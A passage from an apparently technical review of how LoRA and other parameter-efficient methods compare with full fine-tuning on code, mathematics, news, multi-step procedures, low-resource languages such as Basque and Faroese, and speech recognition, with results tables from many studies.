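The model's age matters because Google's filtering of T5's pretraining text removed most tables, lists and data files. Google kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, and discarded every page that contained a curly bracket to remove stray computer code. Developers now include large amounts of code and structured data in pretraining, so an entry like "food[Indian]" should be much more familiar to a current model than it was to T5. Researchers repeating the test today would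 first have to measure which inputs are still unfamiliar.

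## LoRA on code, mathematics, news and multi-step procedures

Most people who adapt a frozen model now use LoRA, so it matters more in practice whether LoRA also falls behind on unfamiliar text. Researchers have compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on code, mathematics, news and customer-service conversations. These comparisons are only indirect evidence, because none of them scored the inputs for familiarity or rewrote one task in several forms, as An and colleagues did with the restaurant data.

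### Code and mathematics

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, 2024) adapted Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that Meta released in 2023. For continued pretraining, they used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or of mathematical web pages, repeating some of the web pages because they had only 14.7 billion tokens of them. For instruction tuning, which trains a model on questions with their answers, they used about 110,000 examples on programming and 395,000 on mathematics. They applied LoRA to the attention and feed-forward matrices, at rank 16, 64 or 256.

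They tested the code models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and the mathematics models on 1,319 school-level word problems from a set called GSM8K. The table gives the percentage solved:

| Training data | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, 20 billion tokens | 16.2 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematical web pages, 20 billion tokens | 15.8 | 16.3 | 20.2 | 29.3 |
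| Programming instructions, four passes | 35.8 | 41.7 | 49.8 | 47.0 |
| Mathematics instructions, four passes | 58.0 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 64.2 |

On the instruction data, LoRA at a high enough rank matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning reached 49.7% on programming after eight passes through the data, and LoRA at rank 256 matched that score after four. In continued pretraining, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at every rank. Llama-2-7B solved 14.5% of the word problems before any further training. Training on the mathematical web pages raised that by about 15 percentage points with full fine-tuning, 6 with LoRA at rank 256 and 1 with LoRA at rank 16.

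The code gap is less certain than the mathematics gap. At rank 256 it is 3.9 points, or about six of the 164 problems, and each score comes from a single training run. But higher ranks did consistently better from 2 billion tokens onward, so the gap is probably real.

Biderman and colleagues suggest that rank 64 came close to full fine-tuning on the mathematics instructions because English word problems are nearer to the pretraining text than code is. This is a guess, since they did not measure the distance, and their continued-pretraining results are evidence against it. Automatic language detection classed 99.7% of the mathematical pages as English, yet the gap between LoRA at rank 256 and full fine-tuning was more than twice as large on those pages as on Python. On code they list the same learning rate for both methods, although LoRA usually needs a higher one. A better-tuned LoRA might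 have had an even smaller gap on Python, which would make the contrast with mathematics larger.

Comparing the two gaps can't settle much about familiarity, because HumanEval and GSM8K have different scales. Mathematical web text also isn't ordinary prose, since about three quarters of the pages contain LaTeX formulas. The instruction results may have a simpler explanation too. Other researchers made the mathematics instructions by having GPT-3.5 rewrite questions from the training parts of GSM8K and another mathematics set, so the examples closely resembled the test, and a small correction may be enough to learn such a narrow type of question.

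The amount of data mattered as well. On the mathematical pages, LoRA at rank 256 was roughly level with full fine-tuning up to 2 billion tokens, but it was 4 points behind at 8 billion and 9 points behind at 20 billion. The text came from the same collection throughout, so its distance from the pretraining text can't explain why the gap grew.

LoRA's one clear advantage was that the model kept more of its other abilities. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the model averaged 61.7% on three tests of common sense and school science with rank-256 LoRA and 54.5% with full fine-tuning.

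### How much a small correction can hold

In September 2025, Thinking Machines proposed that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning when the training data contain more information than the trained matrices can store. Earlier experiments with synthetic data showed that a network can store about 2 bits per weight. A language model's loss on its first pass through a text is usually about 1 bit per token, and the total loss over the text is an upper limit on the information the model must store to memorise it.

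Biderman and colleagues' experiments allow a rough check. On Llama-2-7B, LoRA at rank 256 trains about 640 million parameters, which could hold roughly 1.3 billion bits. The 20 billion tokens of code contain about 20 billion bits, or about fifteen times that capacity, while the 73 million tokens of programming instructions would fill only a small fraction of it. This matches the table, where rank 256 did worse than full fine-tuning on continued pretraining but kept up with it on instructions.

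The capacity explanation doesn't match the result for rank 64. At 2 bits per weight, a rank 64 correction with about 160 million trained numbers could hold some 320 million bits, more than four times what the programming instructions require. Yet the model with this correction solved 41.7% of the problems after four passes, against 47.0% for full fine-tuning. One reason may be that the 2-bit figure describes how much a network can store after very long training, not how quickly it learns. A correction may become slow to train long before it reaches its capacity.

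Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on a general instruction dataset and a reasoning dataset. At high ranks, LoRA's loss fell along almost the same curve as that of full fine-tuning. At low ranks, it followed that curve at first and then fell more slowly, with the slowdown starting earlier at lower ranks.

Reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a reward for each attempt, needs much less capacity. In one experiment, about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each gave at most 320,000 bits of information, assuming one bit per attempt. Rank-1 LoRA, with about 3 million trained numbers on an 8-billion-weight Llama, matched full fine-tuning.

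Even with enough capacity, LoRA matches full fine-tuning only if it uses a higher learning rate and includes corrections to the feed-forward matrices. Large batches (many examples per update) also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help. On the same 10,000 reasoning examples, the gap widened as the batch size grew.

Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, ran a smaller test on writing clinical notes. LoRA at ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 training examples, while ranks 8 and above matched it. The type of input was the same at every dataset size, so this gap also came from having more to learn.

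LoRA may trail full fine-tuning on unfamiliar text partly because such text takes more capacity to learn. A model needs more bits per token to encode text it predicts badly. If an unfamiliar text started at 4 bits per token instead of 1, the same number of tokens would need up to four times as much capacity, and LoRA would start to trail full fine-tuning at a smaller dataset size. Thinking Machines did not test this, and its supervised experiments used instruction and reasoning data that were probably fairly familiar to recent models. A good test would use two datasets with the same number of tokens but very different starting losses, and find the rank at which LoRA matches full fine-tuning on each.

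### News after the cutoff

News articles contain new facts in a familiar form. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) took models whose pretraining data ended in 2023 or 2024 and trained them further on English educational web pages collected after that date, with 6 billion tokens in the main set. They then tested the models on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions that software had generated from daily news. They scored the answers with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare and common answers equal weight.

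Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, scored 0.46 before this training and 0.51 after full continued pretraining, averaged over questions about events before and after its cutoff. LoRA scored 0.49 at rank 32, 0.52 at rank 128 and 0.51 at rank 256. With its best settings, even rank 32 matched full continued pretraining on the questions about events after the cutoff.

The reported scores are each method's best across several learning rates and scaling factors, apparently chosen on the same questions used to compute those scores. These settings mattered about as much as the rank. At rank 128, scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.52, and one setting at rank 32 gave no gain over the original model.

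A second test used Llama-3.2-3B. Its score on questions after the cutoff rose from 0.484 to 0.540 with full continued pretraining, 0.525 with LoRA at rank 128 and 0.534 with LoRA at rank 256. When Öncel and colleagues repeated their training run for this model, its gain changed by 0.015, so the differences between the three results are too small to rank the methods.

The news result is hard to explain with a simple count of bits. Gemma-3-1B has about a billion weights, so at 2 bits each even the whole model could hold only a third of the 6 billion bits in the text, and neither method could have memorised it all. The news questions probably depend on a small part of the text. Much of the rest was not new, since only 30 to 40% of the pages had web addresses that the crawler had never visited.

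With a similar amount of text, Biderman and colleagues found a clear gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. After 8 billion tokens of Python, LoRA at rank 256 solved 20.8% of the problems and full fine-tuning solved 25.8%. This difference between news and code fits the familiarity account, but Gemma's matrices are also much smaller than Llama 2's. Gemma's vectors have 1,152 numbers, so rank 128 covers a ninth of the possible directions, while rank 256 covers only a sixteenth of Llama 2's 4,096. Recalling a fact may also require less change to the weights than writing a working program.

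### Multi-step procedures

LoRA did far worse on a task where the inputs were ordinary conversation. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow customer-service procedures. Each procedure is a flowchart with decision points and several possible endings. The procedures for travel booking and Zoom support have 14 steps each, and the one for insurance claims has 55. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote training conversations that followed paths through the flowcharts, and the models had to learn the procedures from these conversations alone.

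Claude also played the customers in the test, holding 200 conversations with each version of the model, and scored each conversation from 1 to 5. The main measure was task success, meaning that the model followed the right steps to an appropriate ending. On travel booking, with a Qwen model of 3 billion weights, full fine-tuning scored 4.11, while LoRA scored 2.50, 2.54, 2.44 and 2.10 at ranks 16, 32, 64 and 128. The LoRA models still reached some ending in at least 95% of conversations, but they often skipped decision points or left out required information.

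Dennis and colleagues repeated the comparison on the other two procedures with an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score all the conversations again:

| Procedure | Scored by | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | Claude | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Travel booking | GPT-4.1 | 3.64 | 3.10 | 4.32 |
| Zoom support | Claude | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
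| Zoom support | GPT-4.1 | 4.34 | 4.43 | 4.56 |
| Insurance claims | Claude | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |
| Insurance claims | GPT-4.1 | 3.15 | 3.33 | 4.17 |

Full fine-tuning leads in every row, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the judge. Claude's task-success scores were lower for contradictions and invented details, whereas GPT-4.1's mostly reflected whether the model had gone through the steps. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, LoRA is nearly level on Zoom support and about one point behind on insurance claims, which is still a sizeable gap for inputs in plain English.

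The researchers attribute the gap to rank. They subtracted the original weights from the fully fine-tuned ones and split each matrix of changes into independent directions, ordered by size. The changes were spread over 761 to 1,026 directions on average, depending on the procedure. The 128 largest directions accounted for only 43 to 51% of the change, measured by the sum of squares. By a standard theorem, no rank-128 correction could reproduce more of the change. The share was lowest in the feed-forward matrices, at 26 to 44%.

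Biderman and colleagues had found something similar on Python code. They counted the directions needed to reproduce 90% of the change full fine-tuning made to a weight matrix. After 0.25 billion tokens, this number was already 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank, and it rose with more training. However, they point out that a low-rank solution that works as well may also exist, even though full fine-tuning didn't find one. They also found that adding a little random noise to a matrix produces a change with a similar spread of directions, so some of the measured rank may have no effect on the model's behavior.

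The procedures study also provides evidence that too low a rank does not alone explain LoRA's poor results. On travel booking, the share of the change that LoRA could in principle reproduce rose from 17% at rank 16 to 43% at rank 128, yet the task score fell. Zoom support also required changes in hundreds of directions, but LoRA did fairly well on it.

A badly chosen learning rate could explain part of the gap. Dennis and colleagues used one rate, 0.0002, for every LoRA run. They argue that a different rate would not have helped, because LoRA's loss on held-out conversations was lowest in the third pass through the data and then rose. But too high a rate can also cause an early rise. Biderman and colleagues, who used a different optimizer, halved the same rate at rank 256 because training became unstable. Similar instability would fit the fall in the travel scores at higher ranks. When Alderete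 and colleagues trained models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, LoRA on the encoder scored 3.4 points lower at 0.0002 than at a quarter of that rate.

The LoRA models may also have been badly overfitted, especially at higher ranks. For full fine-tuning, Dennis and colleagues kept the version with the lowest held-out loss, but they say only that the LoRA models were trained for 20 passes. Repeating the experiment with several learning rates and the best version of each model would show how much of the gap remains.

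In this study, LoRA at rank 32 reached a lower held-out loss than full fine-tuning, 0.81 against 0.89, but produced worse conversations. The researchers conclude that LoRA learned the wording of the conversations without the procedure. If so, models with equal loss can behave differently, which would weaken Thinking Machines' supervised results, since they are based on loss. But the loss of 0.81 comes from the third pass and the conversations may come from the twentieth, so the loss and the conversations may describe quite different models.

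### What the model learns to write

Alderete and colleagues showed that the gap can also disappear when the inputs stay exactly the same. They used the text-generating version of their 400-million-weight model and 29,095 prompts that people had already labelled safe or unsafe. In one setup, an added layer gave the label. In another, the model wrote the word "safe" or "unsafe". In the last, it wrote that word and then a sentence explaining why. A larger Mistral model had written these reasons after seeing the correct label. The scores are averages of the accuracy on safe prompts and the accuracy on unsafe ones:

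| What the model produces | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A label from an added layer | 78.0% | 80.8% |
| The word "safe" or "unsafe" | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| The word, then a reason | 82.7% | 82.6% |

Requiring the model to write a reason after the label raised LoRA's score by 4.0 points and full fine-tuning's by only 1.3, which closed the gap. The researchers had expected LoRA to fall further behind as the required output became more demanding. Because the model writes the label first, the reason can't have influenced the label during the test, so it must have changed what the model learned.

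To find out how, they retrained the LoRA model with other sentences in place of the reasons. A fixed sentence of about the same length brought no gain, so the extra length alone did not help. Reasons written for a different prompt with the same label kept 60% of the gain, and reasons for any other prompt kept 42%. Much of the benefit therefore did not require reasons that described the prompt. They note that the model learned the fixed sentence within a few hundred steps, after which it contributed almost nothing to training, while the varied sentences remained hard to predict. They suggest that LoRA may depend more than full fine-tuning does on this continuing training signal, but they have not tested this.

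The 2.7-point gap probably overstates the benefit of the reasons, because Alderete and colleagues did not tune the learning rate for this version of the model. When they halved the learning rate and retrained the text-generating LoRA model that writes just the word, its score rose by 1.7 points, which would reduce the gap to about one point. They did not retrain the version with reasons at the lower rate, so the benefit of the reasons at well-chosen rates is unknown.

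## LoRA on languages the model barely saw

Languages are a clearer case of unfamiliar input than code or news, because developers sometimes publish each language's share of a model's pretraining text. Meta reports that Basque made up less than 0.005% of Llama 2's pretraining tokens. Several groups have taught such languages to pretrained models with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning in some of these experiments and better in others, and the experiments differed in much more than the language.

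### Basque

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, continued pretraining Llama-2-7B on a corpus of 4.7 billion Basque tokens. They trained one version by updating every weight and another with LoRA at rank 512, which trains about a fifth as many parameters as the full model has. In a further version, they updated every weight and used English text for 20% of the training tokens.

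They measured perplexity on Basque text that the models had not seen, and accuracy on multiple-choice tests written in Basque, where guessing scores about 26%. They also built a test called Copain that doesn't depend on knowing any particular language. Each prompt shows a few short lists of numbers or letters, each followed by one of its items. The model has to work out the rule for choosing the item, such as picking the largest number, and apply it to a new list.

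| Version of Llama-2-7B | Perplexity on Basque | Basque tests | Copain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.64 | 27.4% | 44.7% |
| Full, Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9% | 20.1% |
| LoRA, Basque only | 3.68 | 28.0% | 39.6% |
| Full, Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1% | 43.4% |

LoRA almost matched full fine-tuning on perplexity. Measured in loss, the logarithm of perplexity, it achieved about 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. This is surprisingly good if capacity is what limits LoRA, because the correction could hold only about 2.8 billion bits at 2 bits per trained number. The Basque text amounts to more than 8 billion bits, even at the trained model's loss.

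Both Basque-only models reached low perplexity but scored within a few points of chance on Basque tests. Only the model also trained on English text improved much. Elhady and colleagues did not combine LoRA with English text, so it is unknown whether LoRA would have matched the best recipe.

LoRA preserved the model's existing abilities much better than full fine-tuning did. Picking a random item from each Copain list would score about 31%. The model fully fine-tuned on Basque alone scored 20.1%, so it had largely lost the ability to follow a pattern in its prompt. Its weights moved further in the first ten training steps than the Basque-and-English model's did in the whole run. The LoRA model's weights moved least. Elhady and colleagues suggest that such a tight limit on movement can hinder learning the language. Their figures are weak evidence for that, since full fine-tuning on Basque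 alone did about as badly as LoRA on the tests.

This kind of forgetting may depend on how unfamiliar the language is. Llama 3.1, a later model that scored 42.3% on the Basque tests before any extra training, kept almost all of its Copain score after full continued pretraining on Basque alone (41.2%, down from 41.3%). A very unfamiliar language may therefore hurt full fine-tuning as well as LoRA, by making the model lose abilities it already had, and a comparison that measures only perplexity misses that loss.

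### Faroese

Faroese has about 70,000 speakers and far less text online than Basque. In *Family Matters*, Kunz, Debess and Simonsen (2025) adapted the two smallest SmolLM2 models, with 135 and 360 million parameters, to Faroese using a web corpus of 95 million tokens. Both models had been pretrained mostly on English. They trained for five epochs, repeated each run with three seeds and tried several learning rates. They applied LoRA only to the feed-forward matrices, at rank 256.

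They scored linguistic acceptability by how often a model gave a correct sentence a higher probability than a corrupted copy. For comprehension, the model had to prefer the right answer, topic or sentiment for a text over a wrong one. Guessing scores 50% on both. Some models went straight from English to Faroese, while others first had a stage of training on a related language such as Icelandic:

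| Model and starting point | Method | Perplexity | Acceptability | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135M, from English | Full | 5.26 | 87.3% | 63.2% |
| 135M, from English | LoRA | 4.21 | 91.1% | 64.1% |
| 360M, from English | Full | 4.20 | 89.2% | 66.3% |
| 360M, from English | LoRA | 3.54 | 92.0% | 71.4% |
| 360M, via Icelandic | Full | 3.69 | 91.5% | 73.3% |
| 360M, via Icelandic | LoRA | 3.21 | 93.1% | 75.4% |

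LoRA leads in all these comparisons, but its lead on comprehension depends on the starting point. When the larger model started from Danish instead of Icelandic, full fine-tuning scored 74.3% and LoRA 72.6%. The best comprehension score, 76.6%, came from a fully fine-tuned model whose starting point combined the weight changes from five Scandinavian languages, while LoRA's best was the 75.4% in the table.

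Two native speakers with linguistic training then rated text from four of the 360-million-weight models on a scale from 0 to 5. There was no clear difference between the methods at finishing a cut-off sentence, where average ratings ranged from 3.36 to 3.44. For summaries, the fully fine-tuned models scored 2.9 and 3.0 on completing the task, while the LoRA models scored 1.0 and 1.2. On the summaries' language quality, the fully fine-tuned models scored 3.8 and 4.1, and the LoRA models scored 1.8 and 2.0.

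The largest gap in the study is on summaries, and it is also the least reliable result. Before the models wrote summaries, Kunz and colleagues trained them further on only 151 examples, with LoRA at rank 16, and held out 16 of those examples to choose the settings. They list the same learning rate of 0.00005 for both methods, although LoRA usually needs a higher one, and they warn that the LoRA models may not have trained well. Still, measuring only perplexity and acceptability would have missed the problem.

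### Sardinian

Ballore adapted Qwen2.5-3B to Sardinian in two stages. The first was continued pretraining on 11.5 million tokens of Sardinian plus some text in related languages, and the second was instruction tuning on about 14,400 pairs of prompts and answers. Ballore used only full fine-tuning for the continued pretraining because Biderman and colleagues had found that LoRA does worse when the new domain is far from the pretraining text. The study therefore assumes that this finding holds for the stage in which the model learned Sardinian, without testing it there.

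In the instruction-tuning stage, Ballore compared full fine-tuning with four forms of LoRA. Rank-stabilised LoRA (rsLoRA) multiplies the correction by α/√r instead of α/r, which keeps it from becoming too weak at high ranks. With α and *r* both 256, the multiplier is 16 instead of 1. DoRA splits the weights into a size and a direction, applies a low-rank correction to the direction and trains the size separately. The BLEU scores for translation were:

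| Direction | Before instruction tuning | Full | LoRA, rank 64 | rsLoRA, rank 128 | rsLoRA, rank 256 | DoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Sardinian | 17.3 | 21.0 | 23.6 | 25.3 | 28.5 | 23.0 |
| Italian to Sardinian | 12.7 | 16.5 | 18.5 | 19.6 | 21.3 | 17.7 |
| Sardinian to English | 33.5 | 38.1 | 39.6 | 40.7 | 41.3 | 39.0 |
| Sardinian to Italian | 16.5 | 18.1 | 16.5 | 16.9 | 17.6 | 16.5 |

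All four forms of LoRA beat full fine-tuning on translation into Sardinian. Ballore's explanation is that the model had already learned Sardinian by then, so it needed little further adaptation, and LoRA's low-rank limit protected what it had learned.

At a learning rate of 0.00001, full fine-tuning probably did not learn enough from two passes through the data. It ended with a loss of 1.19 on the training data and 1.11 on held-out data, against 0.87 and 0.75 for rsLoRA at rank 256. Overfitting would have produced a low training loss and a high held-out loss, but both were high. A higher learning rate might have removed much of the 7.5-point gap. The comparison among ranks has a similar problem, because the multiplier rose with the rank, from 2 to about 11 and then to 16.

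BLEU scores also failed to reflect large differences in content. When asked about the footballer Gigi Riva, the rsLoRA model at rank 256 gave a correct biography, the fully fine-tuned model gave a vague but accurate one, and the ordinary LoRA model invented a World Cup win. The rank-128 model had a better BLEU score than ordinary LoRA in every translation direction, but made worse factual errors and put fragments of Chinese into Sardinian sentences. These judgements come from one native speaker, Ballore, who read answers to eleven prompts.

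DoRA's poor results in Sardinian may not generalize. *Which LoRA?* (Wijewardhana, Reyes and Ranathunga, 2026) compared ordinary LoRA with four variants, including DoRA, on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The model was trained on 5,000 examples of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, mixing English with Urdu, Swahili or Hindi, with three seeds. Scores in the target languages did not differ significantly between the variants. Raising the rank from 8 to 16 lowered LoRA's average from 67.9 to 64.2, and rank 32 raised it to 68.8, so differences of a few points can depend on the rank. These comparisons did not include full fine-tuning.

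### Two hundred languages at once

In *MoE-LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation*, Srivastava, Dag and colleagues (2026) tried to improve Llama-3.1-8B on many languages with a single correction. They compared eight methods, most of which train several small corrections for each matrix and a router that sets how much of each to apply. After a search on ten languages, they trained five routed configurations and ordinary LoRA at ranks 2 and 4, once on 96 languages and once on 200.

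All 14 resulting models did worse than the original on Belebele, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension, typically by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points depending on the model. Yet 13 of the 14 predicted translated sentences significantly better than the original did, so, as with Basque, better prediction of a language did not bring better answers in it. The improvement in prediction was small, at 0.4 to 1.4% fewer bits per byte. Each comparison is within one language and one tokenizer, which avoids the problems with comparing bits per byte across scripts.

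Ordinary LoRA at rank 2 trained 5.2 million parameters, which could hold about 10 million bits, on 2.4 billion tokens in the 200-language run. The capacity argument predicts small gains from so few parameters on so much text. Rank 2 also did best in the ten-language search, but that search used one learning rate throughout and gave every configuration the same number of hours, so the faster low-rank runs trained on more text.

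Languages in which the original model was weaker tended to gain more. The rank correlation between starting score and gain was between −0.58 and −0.80 on three of the four benchmarks. LoRA can evidently improve a model in languages it handles very poorly. But Srivastava and colleagues did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, which might have produced larger gains in those languages.

*Donors and Recipients* (2025), which examines how training on one task or language affects others, includes a small direct comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning across languages. The average gain from LoRA at rank 32 was within 0.04 percentage points of the gain from full fine-tuning. But the two methods agreed on whether a score rose or fell in only about 67% of cases, so the near-zero average difference averages out many differences in both directions.

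### Speech

Speech recognition lets us compare more languages under the same conditions. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript, so lower is better.

Imam, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *Full Fine-Tuning vs. Parameter-Efficient Adaptation for Low-Resource African ASR*, adapted the small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to Hausa, Yorùbá and Igbo. They trained on 60% of a total of ten hours of recordings and kept each speaker in only one of the training, validation and test sets. DoRA averaged 22.0% and full fine-tuning 22.1%, and the two remained tied across three seeds. Ordinary LoRA, which they ran once, averaged 23.3%.

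A much wider gap appears in *MambAdapter* (2026), which tested Whisper on five languages that it transcribes poorly without adaptation. LoRA averaged 57.3% and full fine-tuning 45.2%. The gaps by language in the two studies were:

| Language | Study | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA's errors relative to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yorùbá | Imam and colleagues | 20.1% | 21.7% | 1.08 |
| Hausa | Imam and colleagues | 22.4% | 23.4% | 1.04 |
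| Igbo | Imam and colleagues | 23.8% | 24.9% | 1.05 |
| Esperanto | *MambAdapter* | 18.2% | 27.0% | 1.48 |
| Central Kurdish | *MambAdapter* | 46.2% | 57.0% | 1.23 |
| Abkhaz | *MambAdapter* | 46.8% | 62.4% | 1.33 |
| Kabyle | *MambAdapter* | 53.0% | 67.8% | 1.28 |
| Kinyarwanda | *MambAdapter* | 61.7% | 72.3% | 1.17 |

Neither set of languages clearly shows LoRA falling further behind as the language gets less familiar to the model. Whisper's official list of languages includes Hausa and Yorùbá but not Igbo, yet LoRA's gap on Igbo is about the same as on Hausa and smaller than on Yorùbá. In the other study, Esperanto has the largest relative gap, even though it takes most of its vocabulary from European languages. But in percentage points, Esperanto has the smallest gap of the five languages (8.8) and Abkhaz the largest (15.6), so the result in that study depends on whether the gap is measured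 as a ratio or a difference.

The placement of LoRA probably explains part of the difference between the studies. *MambAdapter* applied LoRA only to Whisper's encoder, which processes the sound. The decoder, which writes the words, stayed frozen, although it had to spell languages it had hardly ever written. Another kind of adapter in the same position, with the same number of trained parameters, averaged 50.7%, so LoRA was also a poor choice there.

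One small experiment does fit the distance account. *Speech Recognition for Automatically Assessing Afrikaans and isiXhosa Preschool Oral Narratives* (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on recordings of young children telling stories. With five minutes of training speech for each language, LoRA had a lower error rate than full fine-tuning on Afrikaans (41.1% versus 47.4%) but a higher one on isiXhosa (88.7% versus 80.4%). Whisper's list of languages includes Afrikaans but not isiXhosa. However, neither isiXhosa model is usable with an error rate above 80%, and other differences between the two languages could explain the result.

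LoRA can also do much worse than full fine-tuning on a language with plenty of data. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-Supervised Models for Arabic Speech Recognition* (Alshehri, Al-khatib and Amro) reports error rates of 23.0% for full fine-tuning, 36.1% for LoRA and 45.2% for an early attempt with DoRA. The model, XLS-R, was pretrained on recordings without transcripts, so it had to learn to produce text as well as to handle Arabic. That change of task may matter more than the language.

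### Distance, data, model size and overfitting

Kunz and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test of distance. They repeated their Faroese experiment on Northern Sámi, a relative of Finnish, and on Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany, using the 360-million-weight model. For each language, one model went straight from English to the target and others first trained on a related language. The target text is the same in both cases, but it is less foreign to the model that has already read a relative. The comparison thus resembles An and colleagues' rewriting of the restaurant entries, except that it changes the model and not the input. The perplexities were:

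| Target language | Starting point | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faroese | English | 4.20 | 3.54 |
| Faroese | Icelandic | 3.69 | 3.21 |
| Northern Sámi | English | 6.52 | 6.80 |
| Northern Sámi | Finnish | 6.09 | 5.15 |
| Upper Sorbian | English | 7.40 | 8.53 |
| Upper Sorbian | Czech | 6.44 | 5.87 |

On Sámi and Sorbian, LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning when the model is adapted directly from English, but better when the model is first trained on a related language. This is the best evidence in these studies that an unfamiliar language hurts LoRA more than full fine-tuning. Overfitting does not easily explain the result. It hurts full fine-tuning more, especially when there is little text, so the smaller Sámi and Sorbian corpora should have favoured LoRA.

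The size of the gap does not follow linguistic distance, however. LoRA was further behind on Sorbian, which is Indo-European like English, than on Sámi, which is not. The related-language stage also gave the models much more training, which may have helped LoRA for reasons unrelated to the language. Kunz and colleagues reused their Faroese settings for the other languages. Five passes through the Faroese corpus come to only about 900 training steps at their batch size, and the smaller corpora gave fewer, so LoRA may have needed more steps or a higher learning rate. LoRA was also slightly ahead at choosing the correct sentence, even when the models were adapted straight from English.

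For Faroese, overfitting is a likely reason for LoRA's lead. The text was short, the models saw it five times, and a limited correction cannot memorise as much of it. Kunz and colleagues also suggest that LoRA's stronger constraint helps with small corpora. The lead was larger on the smaller model, but rank 256 is hardly a tight limit for either model. Their vectors have only 576 and 960 numbers, so the correction covers between a quarter and a half of the possible directions. Elhady and colleagues used rank 512 on Llama-2-7B, which covers only an eighth.

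A study of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, shows how much LoRA's rank can matter with a small model and little text. *Adapting Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) reports that GPT-2 medium, which is about the same size as the larger SmolLM2 model and was also trained on English, reached a perplexity of 3.34 after full fine-tuning on 10,000 documents. LoRA reached 5.93 at rank 16 and 6.53 at rank 8. In the Faroese study, which also used a small English model and little text, LoRA beat full fine-tuning, but its rank was at least 16 times higher. Bashkir also uses the Cyrillic alphabet, which GPT-2's tokenizer handles poorly, so the rank may not be the whole explanation.

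At high ranks, the amount of training text predicts how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning at least as well as the text's distance from the pretraining data does. LoRA did better on 95 million tokens of Faroese and was nearly level on 4.7 billion tokens of Basque. In Biderman and colleagues' experiments, it was clearly behind after 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, almost all in English. Separating the two effects would require equal-sized corpora from languages at several distances, with the rank and learning rate tuned for each.

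## When keeping the weights frozen helps

People often use an adapted model on inputs that differ from the examples it was trained on, such as giving a Thai document to a summariser trained on English. In these cases, a frozen model sometimes does better than a fully fine-tuned one. This is compatible with An and colleagues' results, which concern a different shift, between the pretraining text and the task.

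### From Wikipedia to textbooks

Lester and colleagues trained T5 on SQuAD once with prompt tuning and once with full fine-tuning. They then tested both models on six other question-answering sets without any further training, having used only SQuAD scores to decide which saved version of each model to test. The scores are F1, which here measures how far the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one:

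| Test set | Source of the texts | Prompt tuning | Full fine-tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 94.8 | 94.9 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | School textbooks | 66.8 | 54.3 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical texts | 79.1 | 77.9 | +1.2 |
| RACE | Exams | 60.7 | 59.8 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.8 | 88.4 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | Films | 67.7 | 68.9 | −1.2 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 67.1 | 68.9 | −1.8 |

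Lester and colleagues conclude that prompt tuning gains more over full fine-tuning when the domain changes more. They cite the textbook and biomedical sets, and DROP, where full fine-tuning won and the texts come from Wikipedia, as SQuAD's do. Other results fit less well, since prompt tuning was slightly ahead on RE, which also uses Wikipedia, and full fine-tuning won on the film set. DROP is also an odd example of a small shift, because its questions require counting and arithmetic that SQuAD's mostly don't.

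The average difference over the five sets other than TextbookQA is −0.1 points, so nearly all the evidence comes from TextbookQA. The lead there is more than three times the standard deviation of either method, so it is probably not luck, but it could be specific to those textbook questions.

A test on paraphrases gave a similar but smaller result. One data set has pairs of Quora questions labeled by whether they are duplicates, and another has pairs of news sentences labeled by whether they mean the same thing. When Lester and colleagues trained on the Quora questions and tested on the news sentences, prompt tuning reached 76.3% accuracy and full fine-tuning reached 73.1%. In the opposite direction the methods were about level. Prompt tuning had higher accuracy (75.4% to 74.9%) but lower F1 (69.7 to 70.9).

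### From English to other languages

A change of language between training and test is a much larger shift. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation*, Vu, Barua and colleagues (2022) trained mT5, the multilingual version of T5, to summarise how-to guides in English. They then had it summarise guides in 17 other languages, each in the guide's own language. They scored the summaries by how many tokens, rather than words, overlapped with a reference summary, because languages such as Thai do not put spaces between words.

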